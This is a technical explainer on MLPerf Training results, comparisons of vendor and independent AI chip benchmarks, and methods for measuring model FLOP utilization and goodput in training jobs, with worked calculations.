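MLCommons's published submission rules require each submitter to review at least one other company's entry. Any objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee made up mainly of working-group chairs and one representative per submitter tries to settle objections by consensus. If it can't, the submitters vote, with one vote each, and a company may vote on objections to its own entry. MLCommons accepts these conflicts of interest because the company's competitors also vote. The committee can waive an error that changes performance by less than 2%.

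The committee's deliberations are confidential, and the website shows only published results. In the example schedule in the rules, submitters receive a summary of the results on the day they submit and then have almost three weeks to withdraw any of their own. A company can therefore see how it compares with its rivals before it decides whether to publish.

Once MLCommons publishes a round, anyone can download the code, the system descriptions and the logs. Submitters in the closed division must supply enough code for a reader to verify the model, the data order, the settings and the evaluation method. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates results after publication and keeps a log of those changes, which is worth checking before using an old score.

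### The June 2026 round

MLCommons (2026) released the latest MLPerf Training round, version 6.0, on June 16. Twenty-four organizations entered 95 different systems, 60% of which had more than one server. MLCommons added two mixture-of-experts tasks, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion weights, 3.6 billion of them active per token, and runs on a single server with eight GPUs.

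Nvidia chips set the fastest time on all seven tasks, as Nvidia reported:

| Task | Chips | System | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 | GB300 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | GB200 | 7.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 | GB300 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | GB200 | 4.46 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 512 | GB300 | 0.40 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 512 | GB300 | 17.1 |
| DLRM-dcnv2 (recommendation) | 64 | GB300 | 0.67 |

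The record DeepSeek-V3 time of 2.02 minutes and the run on 8,192 GB200 chips are separate entries, though Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reads as if they belonged together. In the statements that MLCommons collected, CoreWeave claims the 2.02-minute run, on GB300 chips, and Nvidia describes its own entry as using 8,192 GB200 chips. *MLPerf Training v6.0*, from the investor page What The Chip Happened, uses MLCommons' results table and puts Nvidia's GB200 run at 3.34 minutes. Attributing the 2.02 minutes to the older GB200 would overstate its speed by 65%.

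The ratio between those two runs is close to Nvidia's general claim that the GB300 trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits the gain to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit. The two chips have the same BF16 peak, so the whole gain appears as higher utilization when measured against that peak.

#### Scale and chip time

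Record times usually come from very large systems, which use their chips less efficiently. CoreWeave described its scaling on DeepSeek-V3 as near-linear, but its times show that the larger systems used more chip time for the same task:

| GB300 chips | Minutes | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

With four times as many chips, the run was 2.7 times as fast and used 46% more chip time. Efficiency per chip falls much more steeply on smaller models. The cloud company Lambda trained GPT-OSS 20B in 96.46 minutes on eight B200 chips. The record run took 7.43 minutes on 512 chips of a newer type, so it was only 13 times as fast with 64 times as many chips.

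Chips in a larger system spend more of their time exchanging data. Submitters also often use larger batches on larger systems, which can increase the number of samples the model needs. Only the data exchange lowers utilization, but the score combines both effects, so separating them requires the sample counts in the logs.

#### AMD's entries

AMD entered multi-node systems for the first time. It trained FLUX.1 on 64 of its MI325X chips, and Oracle, working with AMD, trained it on 512 MI300X chips, the same number as in the largest Nvidia entry on that task. AMD's newest chip in the round, the MI355X, ran two language-model tasks on single eight-GPU servers. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak et al., 2026) puts the MI355X about 5% from Nvidia's B200 on both tasks, which is within MLPerf's normal noise. According to the investor page, Nvidia's newer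 B300 was 21–26% faster than the MI355X.

AMD also used a 4-bit training recipe, MXFP4, for the first time. In this format, every group of 32 values shares one scale factor. Before rounding, the software applies a fixed rotation to each block of values to spread unusually large numbers across the block, so that rounding distorts them less. The rotation cancels out later in the calculation.

The recipe worked from start to finish on Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 2 70B could not reach the quality target with MXFP4 alone. AMD's engineers ran most of that job in MXFP4, then switched to FP8 to recover the lost accuracy, using an FP8 copy of the weights kept in the server's main memory.

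Changes in number format matter for utilization because neither the 4-bit peak nor the 8-bit peak describes the whole job. The investor page counts 64 of the round's 227 results as 4-bit training, 39 in Nvidia's NVFP4 and 25 in MXFP4. Submitters must describe each implementation, and the published code shows where the format changes.

### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. The score is usually throughput, in queries or tokens per second, and the system must meet a minimum accuracy. Some scenarios also limit response time. In version 6.1, from September 2026, Nvidia entered its Rubin rack for the first time and reported up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack. MLCommons has also started MLPerf Endpoints, which tests live services and publishes results continuously.

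Inference scores are weak evidence of how fast a chip trains. Inference involves no backward pass or weight updates, and when a system generates text one token at a time, memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does.

### Calculating utilization from a log

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the usual measure of how well a training job uses its chips. It is the FLOP that training the model mathematically requires, divided by the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The required FLOP exclude extra work that the software creates, such as padding or repeating a calculation to save memory.

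Nvidia's 2025 guide to its version 5.0 entries includes the log figures for one run. A rack of 72 GB200 chips fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, adapting the already trained model to summarize government reports. The run took 91.459 seconds, measured from the log's "run_start" marker to its "run_stop" marker, and processed 3,024 samples of 8,192 tokens each.

The task uses LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This reduces the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token to 4, because the 2 FLOP spent finding how the error depends on each weight are unnecessary when the weights are frozen. The added weights are few enough to ignore.

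3,024 samples × 8,192 tokens = 24.8 million tokens

24.8 million tokens × 4 FLOP × 70 billion weights = 6.9e18 FLOP

72 chips × 91.459 seconds × 2,500e12 FLOP/s = 1.65e19 FLOP at the BF16 peak

6.9e18 ÷ 1.65e19 = 42%

This leaves out the multiplications in attention that compare tokens with one another, which matter more when samples are long. The standard count for them is 12 × layers × width × sample length for each token. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so attention adds 6.4e10 FLOP per token, or 23%. LoRA doesn't reduce this amount, because these multiplications involve no frozen weights.

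| What the estimator counts | FLOP | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 6.9e18 | 42% | 21% |
| Weights and attention | 8.5e18 | 52% | 26% |
| Weights only, at 6 FLOP instead of 4 (wrong for LoRA) | 1.04e19 | 63% | 32% |

Nvidia ran the model's main layers in FP8, so the implied MFU relative to the FP8 peak is about 26%. If attention stayed in BF16, as was common at the time, the effective peak for the mix of formats was about 4,200 TFLOP/s and the MFU was 31%. All of these percentages describe the same run, so each is usable only with its own peak and counting method.

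Several details can throw off a calculation like this:

- The clock keeps running while the system tests the model's quality. The count leaves out the FLOP for those tests, so the chips were slightly busier than the MFU suggests.
- The time and the sample count must come from the same run. Nvidia expects this task to need 3,100–3,200 samples on average, so combining an average count with this run's time would overstate MFU by 3–6%. A published score is an average too, and MLCommons may have scaled it up.
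- Prose descriptions contain slips. Nvidia's guide gives 3,072 samples in one sentence and 3,024 in the log. The batch size was 9, and only 3,024 is a multiple of 9, so the log is right.

#### A check against Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 figures

Nvidia also publishes training speeds outside MLPerf. In an article on its pretraining record, it reported 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. That is 66% of the BF16 peak and 33% of the FP8 peak, somewhat higher than in the Llama 2 run.

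Nvidia also gave this speed as 6,338 tokens per second per chip, which makes it possible to check how the company counts FLOP. Dividing FLOP per second by tokens per second gives 2.6e11 FLOP per token. The simple rule of 6 FLOP for each of the 37 billion active weights gives 2.2e11. Attention and an extra output trained alongside the main one could plausibly account for the difference, so Nvidia doesn't seem to be inflating its count.

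Nvidia compared the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s with 606 from "earlier GB200 NVL72 results" and called it roughly a threefold gain in one generation. The ratio is 2.7, well above the largest gain in MLPerf for the same pair of chips, which was 1.6. Much of the difference probably came from better software, since the 606 is an older result. Nvidia reported that software alone raised the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months. A forecaster who treated the threefold gain as hardware progress would be including software improvements that GB200 owners may also be getting.

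### What a result can tell a forecaster

An MLPerf result is the speed a real system reached while running a whole training job to a quality target. This makes it much closer to a working speed than the chip's peak or a GEMM test result. But the engineers behind it spent months tuning a handful of models, so it is best read as the upper range of what a capable developer might achieve with a similar model, chip and number of chips.

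The runs are very short, so they don't capture the time developers lose to failures and restarts over months of training. At Nvidia's record speed per chip, CoreWeave's 2.02-minute run would have processed about 6.3 billion tokens, or about 100 steps at the minimum batch size. DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. Hardware rarely fails in two minutes, and a company can pick a quiet moment and healthy machines. Nvidia treats speed and reliability separately and offers its MLPerf results as evidence only of speed.

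The systems are also small by the standards of the largest AI companies. The biggest entries had 8,192 chips, while Nvidia describes production runs on hundreds of thousands. The round's results don't show how efficiency changes between those sizes.

A chip at a shared site can run under different conditions from a similar chip in a benchmark. The benchmarking company KRAI ran Nvidia's version 5.0 code for Llama 2 70B on Isambard-AI, a British national research computer with GH200 chips. After adapting the code to the site's software, KRAI found the task took 30–35% longer than on the same number of H200 chips, which have the same basic design. KRAI attributed the gap mainly to power, since the GH200s were drawing about 510 watts and the H200s about 700. A forecaster who applied the H200 result to Isambard-AI would overstate its speed by about a third.

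### Tuning and selective submission

MLCommons defends the suite by pointing to its common tasks, open code and quality target. The target matters most for low-precision formats. AMD's MXFP4 recipe could not train Llama 2 70B well enough on its own, so AMD's MLPerf time had to include the slower FP8 phase. A plain speed test would have credited AMD with the full MXFP4 speed. Pavan Yalamanchili, who co-chairs the working group, argues that MLPerf comparisons let buyers see which competing 4-bit method performs best for their needs.

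Critics accept that the tests are standardized but doubt that the results carry over to other work. *Framing AI System Benchmarking as a Learning Task* (2025) draws on its researchers' experience with MLPerf to argue that a few chip makers over-optimize their entries, and that others can rarely reproduce the results "out of the box" on other models, software versions or hardware. It adds that MLPerf covers only a dozen or fewer combinations and lags behind the models people use. The paper mainly discusses the inference suite, and MLCommons has since added DeepSeek-V3 to the training tasks, but the point about tuning applies to both the training and inference suites.

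AMD's partners submitted results on the two language-model tasks that came within 6% of AMD's own. This is some evidence against the critics, because other companies can repeat a tuned result. But the partners used the same models and the same family of chips, and the critics don't dispute that tuned results can be repeated under those conditions.

Nvidia's documentation supports the critics on whether benchmark speeds transfer to other training runs. Nvidia tunes each configuration for one system size and warns that a modified version may not perform as well. For version 6.0, it wrote routines that merge several steps of a mixture-of-experts model into one. Together with a change that removed the CPU from the main loop, these made GPT-OSS 93% faster and DeepSeek-V3 more than 8% faster. Nvidia releases such work in its software libraries, so developers with similar models eventually benefit.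 A developer who had an unusual model, or who trained before the release, would have run at closer to the old speed.

Companies also choose what to enter. Of the 227 results in version 6.0, 197 came from Nvidia chips and the rest from AMD's. AMD chips appeared on three of the seven tasks but on none of the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. AMD's chips may do badly on those tasks, or its engineers may not yet have prepared an entry, and the results don't show which. Submitters can also withdraw weak results before publication, so the published ones probably lean towards each company's best.

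MLPerf version 6.0 has no results for some chips that matter for forecasts. Google submitted DeepSeek-V3 results on Nvidia GPUs but submitted no results for its own TPUs. Amazon and Huawei, which also design AI chips, did not submit. A forecaster who uses an Nvidia result to estimate training speed on one of these chips has to assume that the other company's hardware and software reach the same share of their peak speed.

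MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies that compare results to state any difference in version, division, availability category or number of chips. They also forbid comparing an MLPerf result with one produced outside the rules. This ban stops a chip maker from comparing its tuned score with a rival's untuned one, but it also stops vendors' marketing from comparing a chip's benchmark speed with its speed in a customer's ordinary training run, a comparison that forecasters need.

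## Comparing vendor figures with independent benchmarks

Chip makers run their own MLPerf entries, so a forecaster can check their claims against tests in which someone else runs a whole training or inference job on two makers' chips. Independent testers report results in minutes, tokens per second or dollars per million tokens. A forecaster can convert these results and the vendor's claim into speed ratios, the work one chip does in a given time divided by the work the other does. The comparison is fair only if both ratios cover the same kind of work, in the same number format, on a similar number of chips.

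### AMD's MI300X against the H100

In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), a five-month comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200. The MI300X has a higher specified BF16 peak than the H100 (1,307 TFLOP/s against 989) and more memory (192 GB against 80). But in a matrix multiplication (GEMM) test with matrix shapes from Meta's training of Llama 70B, the MI300X reached about 620 TFLOP/s and the H100 about 720. The MI300X was about 14% slower in this test, although its specified peak is 32% higher.

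They then trained four small or shortened language models with ordinary PyTorch code, which they thought was closer to a typical user's code than a tuned MLPerf entry is. On one server, the Nvidia chips beat the MI300X on every model when the MI300X ran AMD's public software. On two servers, the H100 was 10–25% faster, so the MI300X ran at 0.80 to 0.91 times the H100's speed. The test slightly favored AMD, because the MI300X ran larger batches and the testers did not count the extra training tokens that large batches may require.

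AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has since acknowledged the gaps in the company's software, according to The Decoder (2024). In April 2025, *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) described AMD as working faster than before. By June 2026, AMD (2026) had reported MLPerf Training results for its newer MI355X within 5–6% of the Nvidia B200's. The 2024 ratio is therefore a poor guide to AMD's current chips, but it is still the right kind of evidence for an MI300X job run in 2024.

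### University and national-laboratory tests

Singh and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran training on two US supercomputers, and their results allow a similar comparison for older chips. An AMD MI250X, counting both dies, has 1.23 times the BF16 peak of an Nvidia A100. In training, the MI250X reached 41% of its peak and the A100 reached 51%. That works out to 157 TFLOP/s for each MI250X and 159 for each A100, so the MI250X was 0.99 times as fast.

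Huawei's Ascend 910C has no MLPerf Training results, and the most useful test of it comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Modded-NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight H100s as fast as possible. They moved 27 of the contest's winning programs to eight Ascend 910Cs, kept the training schedule unchanged, and required the model to reach the same quality at the same step, so the two chips did the same work.

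The 910C has about 76% of the H100's BF16 peak. When first moved to the Ascend chips, the programs took 4.0 times as long on average, a speed ratio of about 0.25. An AI coding agent then tuned each program for up to 18 hours, which cut the average to 2.0 times as long, a speed ratio of about 0.50. On four other jobs, including image classification, the time ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.5.

Chen and colleagues also timed one program on the H100 without its compiler, the software that merges many small operations into a few large ones:

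| Program no. 50 of the contest | Seconds |
|---|---|
| H100 with compiler | 128 |
| Ascend 910C after tuning | 257 |
| H100 without compiler | 338 |
| Ascend 910C as first moved over | 563 |

Much of the speed difference between the chips comes from Nvidia's software, since the tuned Ascend beat the H100 when the H100 ran without its compiler. The gap was also smaller on one of the contest's earliest programs, which had less Nvidia-specific tuning. There the tuned Ascend took 1.24 times as long as the H100.

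These ratios would double if the eight Ascend "NPUs" in the test were single dies rather than whole packages. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the 910C as a package of two dies, and software may treat each die as a device. In that case, each NPU would have had 38% of an H100's peak and yet run that early program at 81% of the H100's speed. It is more plausible that the NPUs were whole packages.

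### SemiAnalysis's inference benchmark

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, in October 2025. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) argued in *InferenceMAX™* that inference software improves daily, so SemiAnalysis reruns the benchmark as the software changes. The benchmark measures a curve of total output against speed per user for each chip, because a server that handles many users at once produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, speeding up each user's output from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut output per GPU from about 5,900 to 200. The ratio between two chips' output can change a great deal along such a curve.

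The third version, from August 2026, added AgentX, a test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) started from 393 of their own company's Claude Code sessions. They run the whole suite on more than 1,000 chips. Older scenarios send one prompt of fixed length, such as 8,000 input tokens with 1,000 output tokens. The replayed sessions have many turns, and the median request on DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

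In the newest results, Nvidia no longer comes first in every comparison. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) reported in *The Iron(wood) Throne* on November 5 that Google's TPUv7 beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost when both served Qwen3.5 in FP8. Three weeks later, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that, at all response speeds, Amazon's Trainium3 was cheaper per token than every chip except Nvidia's Rubin.

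These are rankings by cost, and a cheap chip can win one while doing less work per hour. SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly cost for most chips, so the speed ratio can be recovered:

**speed ratio of A to B = (hourly cost of A ÷ hourly cost of B) × (cost per token on B ÷ cost per token on A)**

SemiAnalysis publishes both cost and throughput for GLM-5.3, so the formula can be checked. An MI355X costs $1.50 an hour and produces tokens at $0.043 per million, while a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour and produces them at $0.037 per million. Dividing hourly cost by cost per token implies that the MI355X has 0.56 times the GB300's throughput, which matches the ratio of the published throughputs.

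The next table applies the method to the MI355X and GB300 on three models. The MI355X's peak 4-bit performance is 10 PFLOP/s, 0.67 times the GB300's 15 PFLOP/s.

| Model | Slow responses | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The last two rows use costs from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. "Slow" and "fast" are different speeds for different models, but those differences are far too small to explain the spread. A forecaster who took one model's ratio as the ratio between the chips could be wrong by a factor of ten.

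### Three ratios for the same chips

Here each figure is the first chip's speed divided by the second's.

| Chips | Peak FLOP/s | Vendor's own benchmark | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X / Nvidia H100 | 1.32 (BF16) | No MLPerf Training entry at the time | 0.80–0.91 (training, 2024) |
| AMD MI355X / Nvidia B200 | 1.1 (4-bit) | 0.94–0.95 (training) | 0.36 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.90 on GLM-5.3 (inference) |
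| Huawei 910C / Nvidia H100 | 0.76 (BF16) | No MLPerf Training entry | 0.25 as moved over, 0.50 tuned (training) |

The B200's dense 4-bit peak is 9 PFLOP/s, a little below the higher-power version in Nvidia's GB200 racks. The B200's independent ratios come from two snapshots of SemiAnalysis's dashboard, *Agentic Inference Costs* for DeepSeek V4 Pro and *Agentic inference costs* for GLM-5.3. These ratios cover inference, so they don't contradict AMD's claim about training, but they show that a near-tie in MLPerf Training is a poor guide to how the chips compare when serving users.

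In all three rows, the peak ratio flatters Nvidia's competitor.

#### Memory

The MI300X had more memory than the H100, and its memory was faster, at 5.3 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Patel and colleagues confirmed a clear lead in speed with their own measurements. The faster memory helped little in training, where matrix multiplication takes up most of the chip's time. Inference depends on memory much more, because a server stores its intermediate results for text it has already read, and an agent's session repeatedly returns to the same long text. In the AgentX runs, a server of B300s, which have 50% more memory than B200s, handled 384 sessions and found 91% of the stored text in GPU memory. A B200 server with 196 sessions found 73%.

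Software often runs far below the speed that a chip's memory allows. A B200 server's memory is fast enough that it could serve GLM-5 to a single user at about 3,000 tokens per second. The best conventional result in SemiAnalysis's data was 256 tokens per second, because the chip spent most of its time starting and stopping thousands of small programs.

#### Interconnect

AMD and Nvidia advertised almost the same link speed between the eight GPUs in a server, 448 gigabytes per second for AMD and 450 for Nvidia. Nvidia's links run through a switch, so any two H100s can use the full speed. The MI300X splits its total across seven links, which leaves 64 gigabytes per second between any two chips. Across servers, the AMD system took about twice as long as Nvidia's to combine results from 32 GPUs, a step that training repeats constantly. Patel and colleagues expected the H100's lead to widen with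 more servers, so their two-server ratio of MI300X to H100 performance probably overstates how well a large MI300X cluster would compare.

Communication links also limit the performance of some Ascend chips. *MindVL* (2025), a paper about training on the older Ascend 910B, reports a bandwidth of 64 gigabytes per second between cards. The 910C test used a single server, so its ratio doesn't include any performance lost when work is spread across servers.

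#### Software

Software differences can outweigh the others. For a couple of months in 2024, the standard PyTorch attention routine ran at under 20 TFLOP/s on an MI300X, less than 2% of its peak. Another fault sent ordinary matrix multiplications to the slower of AMD's two math libraries, much like the problem the Maryland team later had on Frontier. Huawei maintains a separate version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, for its Ascend chips. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, found that it only partly matched the Nvidia version's features, and that how closely it matched varied by release.

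Software also explains most of the result in the DeepSeek V4 Pro row. The fastest way to serve such a model is to spread its expert sub-networks over many GPUs and use separate machines to read prompts and write answers. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis found Nvidia far ahead when these methods were combined with 4-bit arithmetic.

### The vendors' replies

Chip makers can object that independent testers use badly tuned software. In December 2024, AMD asked SemiAnalysis to delay publication so that it could add an unreleased version of its software. With that version, a single MI300X server beat the H100 and H200 on both Llama tests. Patel and colleagues published the result but told readers to rely on the public release, since almost no users would build unreleased code. Which result suits a forecast depends on who ran the job. A large AI company with its own engineers, or with AMD's, could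 have roughly matched the tuned speed, while a university group probably ran the public release.

The second objection, that results improve within months, is well supported. Between February and May 2026, AMD's software work raised the MI355X's best output on Qwen3.5 from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*. The cost of running the same model on Nvidia's GB200 fell 81% in under two months from mid-September. The assumed hourly price did not change, so the speed rose about fivefold.

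Such gains can reverse a ranking. In early October, an MI355X served GLM-5.3 at about twice the speed of a B200. By the November snapshot, the B200's cost had fallen by 53% and the MI355X-to-B200 ratio was 0.90. Training performance on established tasks changes more slowly; AMD's own MLPerf times on the MI355X improved by 13–19% in seven months. An old ratio for a mature training task is therefore still usable, but an inference ratio for a new model may be out of date within a few months.

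Older chips tend to miss software improvements. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the H100 generation's poor results on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, partly to the fact that nobody had written the special routines it needed. Performance ratios against an H100 on new models therefore reflect both better hardware and a lack of software work for the older chip.

### How independent the testers are

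SemiAnalysis borrowed the machines for its 2024 test from several cloud companies, including TensorWave, in which AMD's venture arm had invested. Dozens of AMD engineers fixed bugs during the test, while Nvidia assigned one engineer, who had little to do. Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and others have since donated GPU time worth tens of millions of dollars to SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel launches InferenceMax* (2025). Some of these donors buy chips from several makers and would gain from stronger competition to Nvidia.

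Vendors now take part more directly in independent benchmarks. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Amazon submitted the first Trainium3 results itself. Amazon's chip designers also helped SemiAnalysis validate its hardware tests. Some TPU results came from companies that develop the open-source serving software and work with Google. After the first TPU result, Nvidia had engineers work nights and weekends to produce a competing result, which still cost 1.64 times as much per token as the TPU result across most of the curve.

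InferenceX now resembles a public contest like MLPerf more than an outside inspection. SemiAnalysis chooses the workload, checks accuracy and publishes the settings and logs, so a vendor can't easily invent a result. But vendors do much of the tuning, and chips whose makers take part are tuned the most. The Ascend test has a different bias. Its researchers were presenting a tuning method, and a weak starting point makes the improvement look larger.

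Vendors also choose which results to quote. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Nvidia cited InferenceX for a claim that the GB300 gives up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of its H100 generation. AgentPerf, a rival test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to TechDefused, it found that the GB300 could serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The GB300's peak FP8 performance is only 2.5 times the H200's. Both "up to" figures come from the operating point where the older chip does worst, so neither is a general conversion rate.

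### Which ratio to use

The best ratio for converting one chip's compute into another's comes from an independent test of both chips on the same kind of work, in the same format, with software from about the time of the job. For training, the next best is the vendors' MLPerf Training ratio, treated as an upper limit on the relative performance of the chip with less mature software. Peak FLOP/s is a reasonable substitute only between chips from the same maker and in the format the job used. For example, the GB300's MLPerf gain over the GB200 was close to the ratio of their 4-bit peaks, not their BF16 peaks.

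For inference, ratios of peak performance are a poor guide even within one maker's range. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes memory and chip-to-chip communication, which Epoch AI now uses to compare chips for inference. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

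Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. These are equivalent to 7,600 H100s by the peak ratio, but the independent test puts them at 2,500 with newly ported software or 5,000 after tuning. A developer with that many chips would certainly have tuned its code, so 5,000 is the better starting point, with some allowance for losses between servers. The estimator should then multiply the adjusted figure by the H100's peak performance and utilization, since the 5,000 already accounts for the Ascend's shortfall from its own peak.

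## Measuring the utilization of a training job

Specification sheets don't list utilization, and people who run AI chips use the word for several different measurements. A cloud operator can correctly report 95% utilization for a group of GPUs while the developer training on them correctly reports 20%. Of these measurements, only the developer's, model FLOP utilization (MFU), belongs in the formula for training compute.

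### One job measured five ways

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 1,024 H100s for 30 days. The model has 70 billion weights in 80 layers with a width of 8,192, and each training sample is 8,192 tokens long. In normal running, the system processes 420,000 tokens per second. Five common measurements of this invented job give very different percentages:

| Measurement | What it counts | Value |
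|---|---|---|
| GPU occupancy | Time in which a chip runs any program | 95% |
| Matrix-unit activity | Clock cycles in which the matrix circuits work | 33% |
| Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) | All arithmetic the chips do, as a share of peak | 27% |
| Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | Arithmetic the model requires, as a share of peak | 20% |
| Goodput | Time spent on training steps that the developer keeps | 80% |

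#### GPU occupancy

In the invented job, each chip spends 57 seconds of every minute running a program and three seconds waiting for the next batch of data, so its occupancy is 95%. Monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi, the standard command for checking an Nvidia GPU, call this figure "GPU utilization". *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a program using one of an A100's 108 processing units can show up as 100% utilization.

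*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared occupancy with MFU in almost 3,000 single-GPU training runs on six types of GPU. With one sample per batch, MFU was about 1%, but the Nvidia chips showed 40–55% occupancy. With 128 samples per batch, MFU reached 28–44% and occupancy leveled off near 90%. AMD's MI210 showed 100% occupancy at every batch size because AMD's counter registers only whether the chip is active. Power draw was also a poor guide to MFU, since the chips drew about 60% as much power at one sample per batch as at 128.

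#### Matrix-unit activity

Nvidia's data-center monitoring software, DCGM, has more detailed counters. One, SM activity, gives the average share of a chip's processing units that have work loaded. According to *Profiling*, part of Nvidia's documentation for the software, a unit waiting for data from memory still counts as active. A reading of 80% or more is necessary for effective use of the GPU but does not guarantee it.

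Sheinberg and colleagues recorded this counter on a Princeton research cluster of 319 A100s for ten days in fall 2024. It averaged 29% across the cluster and below 5% for half of the 7,399 jobs. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved most of the GPU time, and 95% of the jobs used a single GPU, so these figures are weak evidence about large language-model runs.

Another counter, tensor activity, counts only the cycles in which the matrix circuits (Nvidia's Tensor Cores) are working. In the invented job it reads 33%. The rest of the time, the chips fetch numbers from memory, exchange results with other chips, or run steps such as softmax on other circuits. The counter is an average, so a reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the units work all the time or that all of them work a fifth of the time.

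#### Hardware and model FLOP utilization

The chips in the hypothetical job slow down under load to an average of 1.50 GHz, which is 82% of the H100's 1.83 GHz maximum for this kind of work. Their matrix circuits are busy for 33% of cycles, so the job's HFU, the share of peak arithmetic it performs, is 33% × 82%, or 27%.

Some of that arithmetic is repeated work. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and calculate them again when needed. This technique is called activation recomputation. Recomputing everything adds another forward pass, so each training step takes as much arithmetic as four forward passes instead of three. MFU counts only the three that the model requires, so it is three quarters of HFU, or 20%.

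The gap between HFU and MFU depends on how much the developer recomputes. Nvidia's *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) found that full recomputation made one layer of a 22-billion-weight model take 39% longer. Recomputing only the attention scores and the step that applies them cut the extra time to 7%. With that method, a model with a trillion weights reached 56.3% MFU and 57.0% HFU on 512 A100s.

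#### Goodput

Crashes and restarts took up six of the hypothetical job's 30 days, so its goodput is 80%. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists what counts as lost time: detecting a failure, rescheduling the job, restarting it, loading the last checkpoint, and repeating the steps completed since that checkpoint.

The training compute of the invented job is then:

1,024 chips × 2.59 million seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.20 × 0.80 = 4.2e23 FLOP

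An estimator who used the 95% occupancy figure and ignored the lost days would get 2.5e24, about six times as much.

Multiplying MFU by goodput is right only if the MFU figure leaves out the time already counted as lost in goodput. After each restart of the Beam run, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal MFU. Beam's developers counted this slow period in MFU, not in goodput. Their MFU was 21% in steady running but 18% averaged over all steps, so 18% is the figure to multiply by their goodput. Their goodput was 77%, or about 83% if the 1.7 days when they used the cluster for other purposes are not counted as lost time.

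*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a Google paper about the company's TPU chips, defines goodput more broadly, as the product of three shares. Scheduling goodput is the share of capacity for which all the chips a job needs are available at once. Runtime goodput is the share of that time that produces progress saved in a checkpoint. Program goodput is the time the arithmetic would take at peak speed divided by the time the program takes, so it is the closest of the three to MFU. The hypothetical job would score about 16% on Google's combined measure and 80% on Beam's.

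### The MFU formula

MFU needs no hardware counters. A developer can calculate it from the training speed and the design of the model:

**MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)**

**FLOP per token ≈ 6 × N + 12 × L × H × Q × T**

N is the number of weights active for each token, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), Q the size of each head, and T the sample length in tokens. H × Q usually equals the model's width. The formula comes from Google's PaLM paper. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) and Enskat and Wiesner both give it in this form.

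The 6 is the usual FLOP count per weight, and the 12 comes from two multiplications in attention that involve no weights. For each token in each layer, scoring the token against the others takes 2 × T × width FLOP, and using those scores to combine the other tokens' values takes the same number. Tripling the sum to include the backward pass gives 12 × T × width.

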